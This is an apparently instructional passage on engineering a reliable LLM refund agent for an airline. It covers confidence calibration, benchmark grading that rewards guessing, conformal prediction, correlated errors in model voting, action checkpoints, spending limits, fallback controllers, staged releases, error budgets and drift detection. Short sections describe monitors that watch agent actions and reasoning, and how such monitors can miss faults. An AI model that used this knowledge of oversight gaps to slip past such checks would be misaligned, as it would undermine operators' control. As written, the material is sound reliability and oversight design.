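The agent makes 40 wrong refunds a day, four times the airline's limit of 10. If it hands over every request with medium or low confidence, it makes only 8 wrong refunds and reaches the cap of 1,000 handovers. This works because its confidence separates right answers from wrong ones well. If its confidence were unrelated to whether it was right, handing over 1,000 requests would prevent only about 4 wrong refunds, and the airline would have to hand over 7,500 to meet its limit.

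To choose a threshold from the costs, the airline also needs good calibration. If a handover costs $4 of staff time and a wrong refund costs $200, the agent should act only when its probability of being right, p, satisfies

(1 − p) × 200 < 4, or p > 0.98

Suppose the agent is right on only 87.5 per cent of the requests for which it reports 98 per cent confidence. Acting on one of these requests then costs $25 on average, six times as much as handing it over.

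Temperature scaling can correct this. It divides the logarithm of the odds by a number, T, to get the corrected confidence. Engineers run the agent on requests with known answers and choose the T that makes the corrected confidence fit the results best. With T = 2, odds of 49 to 1 become 7 to 1, so a confidence of 98 per cent becomes 87.5 per cent. A simpler method is to group the requests by confidence and replace each group's stated figure with its observed success rate.

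Temperature scaling keeps the requests in the same order of confidence, so it can't improve discrimination. Very high confidence is also hard to verify. By the zero-failure bound, it takes about 3,000 requests in the highest-confidence group, all successful, to show that the group's success rate is at least 99.9 per cent.

Reinforcement learning, in which developers reward the answers they prefer, can make a model's calibration worse. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) reprints OpenAI's results for GPT-4 on multiple-choice questions. The model was well calibrated after its initial training on text, but less so after reinforcement learning.

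### Why language models guess

Hallucinations are plausible but false statements by a language model. Kalai and colleagues argue that some would arise in initial training even if the training text contained no errors. They use the model's probabilities to judge whether given statements are valid, and prove that the model's error rate when writing statements is at least roughly twice the error rate of those judgments.

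Some facts, such as birthdays, follow no pattern, so a model can't work them out from other facts. Kalai and colleagues conclude that a model's error rate on such facts after initial training should be at least the share of them that appear exactly once in the training text. If 20 per cent of birthdays appear only once, the model should get at least 20 per cent of birthdays wrong. An airline's bereavement policy may also appear on only one web page, which is a good reason to have the agent look it up.

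A model could avoid these errors by declining to answer, so OpenAI's research summary, *Why language models hallucinate*, denies that hallucinations are inevitable. Kalai and colleagues blame their persistence partly on how most benchmarks grade answers. A correct answer earns one point, while a wrong answer and "I don't know" both earn nothing. Since a guess might be right, a model never gains by abstaining. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined gave no credit for abstaining, and the tenth might rate it below a fair answer containing a falsehood.

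*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 factual questions. OpenAI's o4-mini answered nearly all of them and got more than three-quarters wrong. GPT-5-mini abstained more often and made far fewer errors, but o4-mini had slightly higher accuracy.

Their remedy is to penalise wrong answers. Suppose a correct answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0 and a wrong answer loses L points. A model whose answer has a probability p of being right expects to score

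p − (1 − p)L

This is above zero only when p > L/(1 + L). To make answering worthwhile only above a chosen confidence t, the grader sets L/(1 + L) equal to t and solves for L:

L = t/(1 − t)

The penalty is 1 point for t = 0.5, 3 for t = 0.75 and 9 for t = 0.9. The 2025 paper gives 2 for t = 0.75, apparently by mistake. The airline's threshold of 0.98 corresponds to a penalty of 49. Most benchmarks in effect use a penalty of L = 0, which makes any guess worthwhile.

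Other researchers had already proposed penalties for wrong answers. Kalai and colleagues add that each question should state its penalty, so that a model can guess when there is none and abstain when it is high. They want existing benchmarks to adopt this, because developers give less attention to separate hallucination tests. With the penalties stated, GPT-5-mini scored higher than o4-mini.

They also tested a simple way to reduce errors on four models from late 2025: Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. Each model answered a question twice, then judged whether its two answers agreed, and abstained if they didn't. On SimpleQA this reduced wrong answers for all four models, but it reduced correct ones too, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would reject the method. It also takes three calls to the model instead of one.

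Comparing a model's answers across runs catches errors best when its guesses vary. When Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday, and told it to answer only if it knew, it gave three different wrong dates in three attempts. But when they asked it how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK", it answered 2 or 3 in each of ten trials, so two runs could easily agree on a wrong number. Steadier output would make this kind of error harder to notice, and at temperature zero, on fully deterministic software, two runs would always agree and the comparison would find nothing.

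Better grading would plausibly make models more reliable, but this experiment doesn't prove it. It used commercial models with no further training, so it shows which methods a grading rule would favour, but not how a model trained under the new rule would behave. The scheme also treats all wrong answers to a question alike, which the airline can't do.

### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction returns a list of possible answers that is guaranteed to contain the correct one with a chosen probability. Even a well-chosen confidence threshold doesn't provide such a guarantee. According to *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (2021), Vladimir Vovk and his collaborators developed the theory over several decades.

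Suppose the refund agent has to decide which of 20 fare rules applies to a request, and the model gives each rule a probability. The most common version of the method, split conformal prediction, works like this:

1. Collect n past requests that played no part in training, along with the correct rule for each. Here n is 999.
2. Score each request as 1 minus the probability that the model gave to the correct rule. A high score means that the model did badly.
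3. Choose an error level, α, and sort the scores from smallest to largest. The threshold is the score in position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up. For α = 5 per cent, that is 1,000 × 0.95, so the threshold is the 950th smallest score.
4. For a new request, list every rule for which 1 minus its probability is no higher than the threshold.

If the threshold is 0.7, the list contains every rule with a probability of at least 0.3. If the list has only one rule, the agent could apply it, and otherwise hand the request over.

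The guarantee requires the new request and the 999 old ones to be exchangeable, meaning that they were equally likely to arrive in any order. The new request's score is then equally likely to take any of the 1,000 positions in the combined ranking. It has a 95 per cent chance of being among the lowest 950, in which case the correct rule is on the list. The guarantee holds even if the model is inaccurate or poorly calibrated, but a poor model leads to a higher threshold and longer lists.

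The 95 per cent is an average over requests and over possible sets of calibration cases. With one set of 999 cases, the true figure would usually be between about 93.6 and 96.3 per cent. The 95 per cent also does not apply separately to lists with only one rule, which are the ones the agent acts on. If 60 per cent of lists contain one rule and all the misses occur among them, the agent is wrong on 5/60, or 8.3 per cent, of the requests it completes.

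A lower error level requires more data. For the airline's limit of 1 in 1,000, the threshold is the score in position 1,000 × 0.999 = 999, the highest of the 999 scores. With fewer cases there would be no such position, and every list would have to include all 20 rules. Even with 999 cases, there is a 5 per cent chance that the true miss rate is above 3 in 1,000. An error level of 1 in 1,000,000 would require at least 999,999 cases.

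The average can also hide a group of requests with much worse results. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* notes that no method can guarantee the same coverage for every possible input without assumptions about the data. Suppose the correct rule is on the list for 75 per cent of cancelled-flight requests and 98.5 per cent of the others. Cancelled flights normally make up 15 per cent of requests, so the average is 95 per cent. When a storm raises their share to 60 per cent, the average becomes

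0.6 × 0.75 + 0.4 × 0.985 = 0.844

The list now omits the correct rule about 16 per cent of the time instead of 5, because the new requests are not exchangeable with the old ones. The model and the threshold haven't changed.

If only the mix of requests has changed, the airline can estimate the new mix and give more weight to the kinds of calibration cases that have become more common, as in importance sampling. If the airline has changed its fare rules, some recorded answers are now wrong and reweighting can't correct them, so the airline needs new calibration cases.

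## Building a dependable system around a fallible model

Engineers can build a dependable system out of parts that fail. *Safety*, a textbook chapter on machine-learning products, advises them to treat every learned model as an unreliable component, because better training makes mistakes rarer but never rules them out. It borrows Nancy Leveson's example of a tank of flammable gas. Thicker walls make the tank less likely to burst, but if it does, the pressure may be higher and the explosion worse. A valve that releases gas when the pressure rises can make even a thin-walled tank safe. Checks, limits and people outside the model can give the refund agent similar protection. Some make wrong refunds rarer, and others make each one less costly.

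### Majority voting

One way to use unreliable components is to run three of them and take the majority answer. Suppose three models each decide whether to approve a refund, and each is wrong on 10 per cent of requests. The vote is wrong when at least two models are wrong. If their errors are independent, the probability of this is

3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³ = 0.028

Voting has cut the error rate from 10 to 2.8 per cent.

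Now suppose that all three models read the same booking record, and that on 5 per cent of requests a mistake in the record makes all of them wrong. Each model still errs on 10 per cent of requests overall, so on the remaining 95 per cent it errs with probability

q = (0.10 − 0.05)/0.95 = 0.053

The vote's error rate is then

0.05 + 0.95 × [3q²(1 − q) + q³] = 0.058

This is a common-cause failure, in which several components fail at once for a shared reason. It accounts for 5 of the 5.8 percentage points, and adding more models that read the same record would never bring the rate below 5 per cent.

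Sending disagreements to staff would not help much either. With independent errors, the three models would disagree on 27 per cent of requests and all be wrong on only 0.1 per cent. With the shared cause, they disagree on 14 per cent and are all wrong on 5 per cent. Staff never see that 5 per cent because the models agree.

Voting can also be worse than using the best model alone. If one model errs on 1 per cent of requests and the other two on 10 per cent, a majority vote errs on 1.2 per cent, even if their errors are independent. In *More Agents, More Reliable?*, Tunctürk, Papadopoulos and colleagues (2026) had three models read official web pages about nine chemicals and list the hazard statements, ten times for each chemical. On the seven chemicals with more than one statement, GPT-5-mini made no mistakes in 70 runs, Gemini 2.5 Flash failed in 7 of 69, and a small Qwen model failed in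 30 of 70. The majority vote failed once in 70, less often than the two weaker models, but nine chemicals are too few to show whether the vote or GPT-5-mini is more reliable.

The software that counts the votes, called the voter, can fail too. Tunctürk and colleagues calculate that a voter that fails on 5 per cent of demands would largely erase voting's advantage over the middle model. Counting is easy when the answers are codes, but if the models write sentences, the voter has to determine whether two sentences mean the same thing.

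### Do separate versions fail separately?

In N-version programming, several teams write the same program from one specification, and a voter compares the outputs. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested whether such programs fail independently. Students at two American universities wrote 27 programs that decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor at a missile. The students did not discuss the project with one another, and each program had to pass 200 random tests. Knight and Leveson then ran every program on a million test cases and compared its outputs with those of a well-tested reference program.

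Of the 27 programs in Knight and Leveson's experiment, six never failed and 23 were right more than 99.9 per cent of the time. But on some inputs eight programs failed together. If failures were independent, that would happen only about once in five billion tests, even if every program failed on 1 per cent of inputs, which is more than any of them did. Knight and Leveson rejected independence at the 99 per cent confidence level, in a passage that Ganssle quotes on his blog. They had suspected that people tend to make the same mistakes on the hard parts of a problem, and their programmers gave surprisingly similar answers when asked which parts were hardest.

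Some supporters of N-version programming criticised Knight and Leveson's experiment, and the pair responded in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*. Later work by Brilliant, Knight and Leveson (1990) suggests that small differences in how the teams work would do little to prevent shared failures. The question of shared failures matters again because language models have made programs easy to write, and Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) reports that people are experimenting with many implementations of one specification.

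Language models share mistakes too. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time on average, against 33 per cent by chance. In a larger set of 349 models, the figures were 42 and 13 per cent. More accurate models agreed more often on wrong answers, even when they came from different companies and had different designs. Some of this agreement may come from mistakes in the answer key, where good models agree on the right answer and the key marks it wrong. The measure also leaves out how often two models are wrong on the same question, so one can't use it directly in the voting formula.

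*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the forecasting errors of models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google on 568 questions. These figures probably overstate the models' shared faults, because any two sensible forecasters will err in the same direction when something unlikely happens.

*Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj, 2026) measured joint failures directly. In 18,000 trials, one agent handed work to another and fixed rules scored both agents. When both used the same model, they failed together in 90 per cent of the trials in which either failed. If the refund agent and an agent checking it each failed on 10 per cent of requests with this much overlap, they would fail together on 9.5 per cent, compared with 1 per cent if their failures were independent. Some failures may have spread through the handover, but using a different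 model for the second agent reduced the overlap significantly, so sharing a model was at least part of the cause.

Once the models differed, choosing one from a different company brought no significant further gain, but Kim and colleagues found slightly more agreement between models from the same company. An airline that wants a second opinion should therefore start by using a different model for the second agent, then count how often both agents fail on the same requests.

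### A million steps without an error

Voting works much better when errors are random and the answers are easy to compare. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) describes a system called MAKER that used voting to solve the Towers of Hanoi puzzle with 20 disks. The player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, and may never put a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, this takes 2²⁰ − 1, or 1,048,575, moves. In earlier tests, language models working alone usually failed beyond five or six disks.

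MAKER works in three steps:

1. **Splitting.** Each call to the model makes one move. The prompt contains the strategy, the current position and the previous move, and the model returns the next move and the new position.
2. **Discarding.** Software throws away any answer that is in the wrong format or longer than 750 word fragments. In answers longer than about 700 fragments, the error rate rose from about 1 in 1,000 to about 1 in 10.
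3. **Voting.** The software keeps asking until one answer has k more votes than any other. Meyerson and colleagues set k to 3.

Suppose an answer is right with probability p and there is only one possible wrong answer. Take any sequence of votes that ends with the right answer k votes ahead. Swapping right and wrong throughout gives a sequence that ends with the wrong answer k ahead. The original sequence has k more right votes than wrong ones, so it is [p/(1 − p)]^k times as probable as its mirror image. The vote therefore picks the right answer with probability

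1/(1 + [(1 − p)/p]^k)

If p is 0.999, taking a single answer per move leaves practically no chance of finishing the puzzle without an error. The chance is about 35 per cent with k = 2 and 99.9 per cent with k = 3.

Meyerson and colleagues ran the full puzzle with GPT-4.1 mini, a fairly small model, and it made every move correctly. But the errors were not perfectly independent. One move took 18 rounds of voting, and before the software discarded suspicious answers, the first two votes were both wrong more often than would happen by chance.

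The puzzle suited the method unusually well. The prompt supplied the strategy, so the model only had to follow it. A short description of the disks contained all the information it needed, and the moves were similarly difficult. The strategy allowed one correct answer for each move, so the software could compare answers exactly and the researchers could measure p in advance. Meyerson and colleagues acknowledge that a short conventional program can solve the puzzle. They chose it to test whether models can carry out instructions, and leave planning to future work.

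Calculating a refund from a known fare rule is similar to making a move in this puzzle, but ordinary code can do it. Deciding whether a customer's message describes a bereavement is harder to split into smaller steps, and the model may consistently misread certain messages. If it reads one kind of message correctly only 40 per cent of the time, voting with k = 3 lowers its success rate on those messages to 23 per cent.

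### When another agent helps

A second agent can correct the first one's reasoning, or it can bring in facts that the first one lacked. Ao, Gao and Simchi-Levi (2026), in *On the Reliability Limits of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Planning*, separate the two by writing the probability of failure as

V + e

V is the lowest failure probability achievable with the available information, and e is the extra risk from using that information badly. A reviewer can reduce e with the same information but needs new sources to reduce V.

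In one test, specialist agents read service records and sent short reports to a planning agent, which assigned appointments to providers. The planner got five of eight cases right, and so did a reviewer that saw only the same reports. A second reviewer, which could open the original records, got all eight right after reading an average of 2.25 more records per case. Eight cases is a very small sample. The first reviewer had nothing to correct because the planner had already used its reports as well as possible. If the planner had made arithmetic mistakes, a reviewer with the same reports might have helped.

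Suppose the first agent handling a refund writes in its summary that the customer cancelled because of illness, when the customer actually wrote about a missed connection. A second agent that reads only the summary can check whether the airline applied the right rule for illness, but it can't discover the mistake without the original message.

How the agents communicate also affects the result. Pan and colleagues warn that a chain of agents can lose details with each summary, and that a central coordinator can bring down the whole system. Agents that all talk to one another may reinforce a false consensus. Pan and colleagues recommend keeping the agents' judgments separate until there is a good reason to combine them.

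### Checks and limits on actions

**Rule-based checks.** Ordinary code can check each action the agent proposes before it takes effect. Pan and colleagues propose routing every tool call and outgoing message through a separate checkpoint that the agent cannot change. In the refund system, this checkpoint might compare each payment with a separate calculation and confirm that the customer has passed the identity check.

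Suppose the agent proposes 40 wrong refunds among 10,000 requests a day, and a check blocks 90 per cent of them but also blocks 1 per cent of all other requests by mistake. Staff would then have about 136 cases a day to review. If they resolve all of those correctly, 4 wrong refunds remain, which is within the airline's limit of 10.

A check fails when nobody has written the rule a case needs, or when it shares a fault with the agent. If the separate calculation uses the same lookup tool, which leaves out the currency, it will produce the same wrong amount and approve the payment. A sequence of actions can also make no sense even though each action satisfies every rule, as when one customer receives twenty small goodwill payments. Pan and colleagues suggest adding a monitor that looks at whole sequences, though they note that diagnosing which fault occurred, and where, remains difficult.

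**Spending and scope limits.** Limits on the agent's authority reduce the severity of its mistakes. A cap of $500 per refund prevents a single enormous mistake, but the agent could still pay out $5 million over 10,000 requests, so the airline also needs a daily limit. If refunds normally total $1 million a day, a limit of $1.5 million would contain a repeated error, but it could also block legitimate payments on the day of a big storm. A scope limit, such as access to only the verified customer's booking, doesn't block legitimate payments on busy days, but it fails if someone sets the permissions too broadly or the identity check passes the wrong person.

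**Reversible operations.** The airline could hold each payment for a day before releasing it. If checks during that day catch three-quarters of the 40 wrong refunds, only 10 go out. But every customer has to wait, and the delay doesn't help with disclosures or with errors that nobody notices within a day. Recovery can also cause new failures. *The Agent Operating System (AOS)* (2026) points out that switching quickly to a backup is not reliable if the backup repeats an action that has already taken effect, such as paying a refund.

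### A simpler system in reserve

The Simplex architecture, which Lui Sha and colleagues developed for control systems, combines an advanced controller with a simpler one that engineers can analyse thoroughly. The advanced controller normally runs the machine. A monitor tracks the machine's state and switches to the simple controller before the machine reaches a state from which that controller could not recover it. Engineers have to trust only the monitor, the switch and the simple controller.

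Other systems switch to a fallback when their programs disagree. Knight and Leveson describe the slat and flap controls of the Airbus A310, in which two programs ran side by side. If their outputs differed too much, the system disconnected, and backup procedures allowed the aircraft to land safely. In a Swedish railway system, a disagreement turned the signals red.

The airline's simple controller could be the web form that refunds only unused, fully flexible tickets. It can handle 45 per cent of requests, and the rest go to staff. A one-hour outage would send staff about 230 cases, or 23 hours of work. A full-day outage would send them 5,500 cases, or 550 hours of work, and the airline has planned for 100 hours. The fallback would be correct but overloaded. It could also be out of date if the airline changes the refund rules in the agent's instructions but forgets to update the form.

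The monitor may also switch too late or miss the problem. *Safety* suggests handing over when small changes in the input would change the model's answer, but notes that methods for checking this often take as much computation as several thousand runs of the model. At 10 cents a run, 3,000 runs would cost $300 per request, more than the airline loses on an average wrong refund.

### Proving that a small component is correct

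Formal verification proves mathematically that a program meets a specification for every possible input, while testing covers only the inputs tried. Nobody can write a full specification for the language model, but the airline can write one for the small program that releases payments. That specification might require that the total refunded on a ticket never exceed the price paid.

The program starts with r = 0 and accepts a payment x only if

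r + x ≤ f

It then adds x to r. The requirement is true at the start, and every accepted payment keeps it true, so it stays true whatever the agent requests. Even repeated requests can't produce a second full refund.

The proof assumes that the program handles one payment at a time. If two requests arrive together and the program checks both before updating r, it could accept both. The proof also doesn't cover currency, so the program could still refund a Canadian-dollar fare in US dollars. *Safety* warns that wrong assumptions about the surroundings or incomplete requirements can lead to accidents even when the proof is correct. The proof also doesn't rule out a refund that is below the price paid but still wrong.

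### Human review

A person who checks refunds before payment is another component that can fail. Tunctürk and colleagues suggest giving reviewers the cases on which agents disagree and including the reviewers' failure rate in the calculation, but they did not test either suggestion.

The rule-based check above sends staff 136 cases a day, of which 36 are wrong refunds, and misses another 4 wrong refunds. If reviewers catch 90 per cent of the 36, about 8 wrong refunds a day still go out, which is within the limit. Automation bias could lower that share to 50 per cent, in which case 22 would go out, more than twice the limit.

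Reviewing every request would be slower and might work less well. At six minutes a case, reviewing 10,000 requests a day would take 1,000 hours, and a reviewer would see only one wrong refund in 250 cases. About one in four of the cases the check flags is wrong, which gives reviewers more reason to stay alert.

The airline can also make the review more independent by having reviewers work out the refund from the customer's message and the fare rule before seeing the agent's figure. This takes longer than approving a figure on the screen, but a reviewer who starts from the agent's answer and explanation may follow its reasoning. Reviewers also need a way to check the booking record, because someone working from the same wrong record as the agent will probably reach the same wrong amount.

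## Keeping a deployed system reliable as it changes

When the airline or its suppliers change the live refund agent, some earlier test results go out of date. The airline then has to decide which tests to repeat. It also has to watch for rises in the failure rate that don't follow any change it knows of.

### Why evidence expires

*Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models* (2026) lists what an assessment of a language-model service covers: the model's parameters, its instructions, the settings for choosing words, document retrieval, filters, stored answers and the routing of requests. A change in how people use the service, or in the method for judging answers, invalidates a different part of the evidence. The airline could write down its retest triggers in advance:

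| Change | Evidence that expires | What to repeat |
|---|---|---|
| The supplier replaces the model | Nearly all of it, including confidence thresholds | The full test |
| The booking tool renames a field | Results for requests that use the tool | Tests of the tool, then a sample of whole requests |
| The airline changes a fare rule | Recorded answers for the affected fares | New answers, then tests on those fares |
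| The mix of requests changes | The overall failure rate | Nothing, if the rate for each type of request still holds; recalculate the average |
| The refund cap rises from $50 to $500 | The judgment that mistakes are cheap | The hazard analysis and tests of large refunds |

A system's deployment can change while its software stays the same. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026), which deals with robots, includes new users and wider authority among the changes that can end a deployment claim. It recommends targeted tests for minor changes and a renewed evaluation for changes in core behaviour or physical authority.

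Some changes come without notice. *Confidently Wrong* (2026) reports that a model's behaviour changed while its name stayed the same. *A Tutorial on Autonomous Fault-Tolerant Control Using Knowledge-Grounded LLM Agents* (2026) therefore advises operators to pin the model version, log it with every decision and replay recorded cases at every update. According to the tutorial, updates will probably break the output format more often than the reasoning, and software can easily detect a broken format.

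A new model can also make the monitoring unreliable. *Recursive Governance* (2026) describes a monitor that compares an agent's reasoning with a baseline from an earlier model. After an update, the monitor may raise false alarms or give a false sense of coverage, so the paper requires operators to suspend the agent until they have built a new baseline. Suspending the refund agent would send about 5,500 cases a day to staff. If the supplier still offers the old version, the airline would do better to keep it running while testing the new one.

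### Releasing a new version

*Agentic Configuration Management (ACM)* (Quessada-Vial, 2026) applies an old software practice to agents. Each prompt, tool, model and policy has numbered revisions that nobody may edit, so any change creates a new one. A release baseline lists the exact revisions that make up one version of the whole system. The airline can use this list to tell which configuration made a wrong refund and to restore an earlier one. Quessada-Vial tested whether her software could represent agents from three different frameworks, but not whether the practice reduces failures.

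The airline might release a new version in five steps:

1. Record the new baseline and what has changed.
2. Run the old and new versions on the same recorded requests, and compare the results case by case.
3. Run the new version in "shadow": it receives copies of live requests, and software records its decisions without carrying them out.
4. Give it 5 per cent of live requests, with a rule for stopping that the airline has set in advance.
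5. Increase the share in stages, and keep the old baseline ready.

The case-by-case comparison matters because overall accuracy can hide new mistakes on requests the system used to answer correctly, as *A Survey on RLOps for Large Language Models* (2026) notes. Suppose the old version makes 10 wrong refunds in 10,000 recorded requests and the new one makes 8. The new version may have corrected 9 of the old mistakes and made 7 new ones. If all 7 involve bereavement claims, the airline may prefer the old version.

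*Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) recommends shadow running for high-risk uses, and limited releases where the model's output directly influences what users do. If a system handles 10,000 refunds a day, a version that gets 1 in 100 wrong makes 100 wrong refunds a day at full release, but only 5 if it receives 5 per cent of traffic. With the same 5 per cent, a version that gets 2 in 1,000 wrong makes one wrong refund a day, so a short trial will probably miss the problem. *Software Engineering for LLM-Based Agents* (2026) describes a similar procedure at the bank Nubank, with versioned prompts, offline tests, gradual release and a separate baseline for each model.

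A rollback should restore the whole baseline, because the old instructions may not work with a tool that has since changed. Rolling back doesn't recover money the agent has already paid out. Pan and colleagues would apply the same discipline to systems that modify themselves. Every update the system keeps would get a version number and independent tests, and a human would confirm the consequential updates.

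### Error budgets

Google's *Implementing SLOs* defines a service-level objective as a target level for a service's reliability. The error budget is the number of failures that the target allows. In Google's *Embracing Risk*, a service with 2.5 million requests a day and a target of 99.99 per cent may fail 250 times a day. Google sometimes sets a stricter internal target than the one it promises customers. The airline's requirement allows about 1.1 per cent of requests to fail in some way, so the airline might set an internal target of 99.5 per cent. At 10,000 requests a day, that allows 50 failures a day, or 1,400 in four weeks.

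Developers want to release changes and operators want stability, and the budget gives them a number they can agree on in advance. Google's *Example Error Budget Policy* halts changes and releases once a service has exceeded its budget for the past four weeks. According to Real Python's *error budget*, the exceptions are top-priority faults and security fixes. If the refund agent's failure rate doubled to 1 per cent, the agent would use up a four-week budget in two weeks.

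However, Google Cloud (2018) warned that if developers keep working during a freeze, their changes pile up and almost inevitably cause a series of broken releases afterwards. A freeze on the refund agent also would not stop customers and suppliers from changing. Google's engineers have some discretion over freezes. In one Google Cloud example, an outage used 70 per cent of a 30-day budget, but releases could continue if engineers judged that kind of fault to be rare or adequately dealt with.

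Like a single average, a single budget treats all failures alike. Google considers it appropriate to take down a service that shows a user's private contacts to somebody else. The airline should likewise follow its rule of stopping the agent after a disclosure, even if most of the budget is left.

### Detecting a rise in the failure rate

Web servers can count many of their own errors as they happen, but the airline learns that a refund was wrong only when somebody checks it. Suppose the airline has just released a new version and wants to know whether the failure rate has risen from 0.5 to 1 per cent. Staff label requests as successes or failures, and after each label the software updates a likelihood ratio, which is the probability of all the labels so far if the failure rate is 1 per cent, divided by their probability if it is 0.5 per cent. The ratio starts at 1. Each failure multiplies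 it by 0.01/0.005, or 2, and each success multiplies it by 0.99/0.995, or about 0.995. The airline raises an alarm if the ratio reaches 100.

While the true rate is 0.5 per cent, the expected multiplier is

0.005 × 2 + 0.995 × (0.99/0.995) = 1

The ratio therefore behaves like the money of a gambler who starts with $1 and makes only fair bets. That gambler has at most a 1 in 100 chance of ever reaching $100, so the chance of a false alarm is at most 1 per cent, however often staff check the ratio.

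If the rate has risen to 1 per cent, the logarithm of the ratio grows on average by

0.01 × ln 2 + 0.99 × ln(0.99/0.995) = 0.00194

for each labelled request. It has to reach ln 100, or 4.605, which takes about 2,400 labelled requests on average. (The last failure usually carries the ratio past 100, which adds about another hundred.) If staff label every outcome, this takes just under six hours of traffic. If they label one in twenty, it takes nearly five days, during which the agent fails about 480 times instead of 240.

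This calculation assumes that the rate rises at the start of the test. After a day of normal operation with every outcome labelled, the ratio would be so low that it would take about 8,000 requests at the higher rate to return to 1. Drift can begin at any time, so software meant to detect it can reset the ratio to 1 whenever it falls below 1. The 1 per cent limit on false alarms then no longer applies. With the same threshold, a false alarm would occur about once in 80,000 labelled requests, or roughly every eight days if staff label every outcome.

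The test is much slower for rare failures. Detecting a rise in wrong refunds from 1 to 2 in 1,000 takes about 12,000 labels. Detecting a doubling in disclosures would take 12 million, or more than three years of traffic. Clustered failures can also trigger the alarm. Seven failures in a row multiply the ratio by 128, so one bad fare rule could trigger the alarm within minutes, even if the agent handles every other fare as well as before.

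Pan and colleagues also recommend watching signals that need no labels, such as changes in the inputs, tool errors and the number of cases the agent hands over. If the agent normally hands over 800 requests a day, chance will rarely move that number by more than about 60, so staff would notice a jump to 1,000 the same day. Customers may just be sending harder requests, but staff would know to label more outcomes.

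### Three bugs that evaluations missed

Between August and early September 2025, three bugs worsened some answers from Anthropic's Claude models. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) traces all three to the software and servers that run the models. Customers who had pinned a model version could not have detected the problem from the version name.

The first bug, from 5 August, sent 0.8 per cent of requests for the model Sonnet 4 to servers meant for much longer inputs. On 29 August, a routine change in how Anthropic spread traffic across its servers raised that share, which reached 16 per cent in the worst hour. Follow-up messages tended to go to the same wrong server, so some users had far more trouble than others. A second bug occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into English answers. The third sometimes removed the most probable next word fragment from consideration.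 An earlier workaround had hidden this third bug until engineers removed the workaround, believing they had fixed the underlying problem.

Anthropic already ran benchmarks and tried new releases on small groups of users first. Its evaluations were too noisy and missed the problem, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. Privacy rules limited which conversations engineers could read, and the symptoms differed between platforms. Users began complaining in early August, but Anthropic did not investigate until late in the month.

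Anthropic rolled back or corrected the faulty changes and added a test for unexpected characters. It also developed more sensitive evaluations and promised to run evaluations continuously on its live systems. These details come from the company's own account, which gives the share of requests affected by the first bug but not the number of wrong answers.

The sequential test could easily have missed the early stage of such a problem. Suppose the refund agent had used this model and the first bug had caused one extra failure for every ten misrouted requests. With 0.8 per cent of requests misrouted, the agent's failure rate would have risen from 0.5 to 0.58 per cent. The likelihood ratio would have kept falling, because it grows on average only when the failure rate is above about 0.72 per cent. With 16 per cent misrouted, the failure rate would have been 2.1 per cent, and the test would have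 raised an alarm after about 500 labels.

### Failure reporting and corrective action

Reliability engineers organise repairs through a failure reporting, analysis and corrective action system, or FRACAS. Suppose a customer reports that the airline's agent refunded a ticket twice. Staff record the failure, its severity and the agent's configuration. Engineers trace it to a repeated payment request, limit each ticket to one refund and test the repair with delayed replies. They add the failure to the recorded requests that every later version must handle correctly. The airline then updates its assurance case, the written argument that the agent is reliable enough.

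Pan and colleagues also count retraining, new instructions and tighter permissions as repairs, and compare the failure rate before and after each one. Such comparisons can mislead. If double payments happen about once a week, there is about a 5 per cent chance of three weeks without one even if nothing is repaired. Teams also tend to make repairs after unusually bad weeks, so an ordinary week afterwards looks like an improvement.

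### Reliability growth and California's self-driving cars

Reliability growth is a fall in the failure rate as engineers find and remove faults. Pan and colleagues looked for it in 479 disengagements that four companies reported while testing self-driving cars in California between December 2017 and November 2019. They assume that the expected number of disengagements in month t, when a company's cars drive x miles, is

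x × exp(α + βt)

so the rate per mile changes by a factor of exp(β) each month. Their estimates give the monthly changes below. The mileage comes from an earlier analysis of the same data by Hong, Min and colleagues (2021), in *Reliability Analysis of Artificial Intelligence Systems Using Recurrent Events Data*.

| Company | Disengagements | Thousands of miles | Per thousand miles | Monthly change in rate | 95 per cent interval |
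|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo | 224 | 2,710 | 0.083 | −2.1% | −5.1% to +1.0% |
| Cruise | 154 | 1,279 | 0.120 | −7.0% | −9.1% to −4.7% |
| Pony AI | 43 | 191 | 0.225 | −13.6% | −20.4% to −6.2% |
| Zoox | 58 | 98 | 0.593 | +0.8% | −3.6% to +5.5% |

Ranking the companies by disengagement counts alone would give the wrong order. Waymo had five times as many disengagements as Pony AI, but its cars drove 14 times as far, so its rate was lower. A failure rate is the number of failures divided by exposure, meaning the miles, hours or requests in which a failure could have happened.

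Disengagements per mile fell measurably for Cruise and Pony AI but not for Waymo or Zoox. Waymo's decline would be almost two standard errors from zero if disengagements were independent. Pan and colleagues widen the standard error to allow for clustering, which reduces that figure to 1.3. They conclude that Waymo should keep monitoring rather than report progress.

Hong and colleagues had used the exact dates and more flexible curves, and found that Waymo's rate fell from nearly 0.1 to about 0.05 per thousand miles. The two analyses are compatible, because halving over the period requires a fall of about 3 per cent a month, which is well inside Waymo's interval. The later analysis therefore neither confirmed nor ruled out an improvement. Pony AI's steep fall also deserves some caution, because all its disengagements in roughly the first 200 days came from two cars that drove very little.

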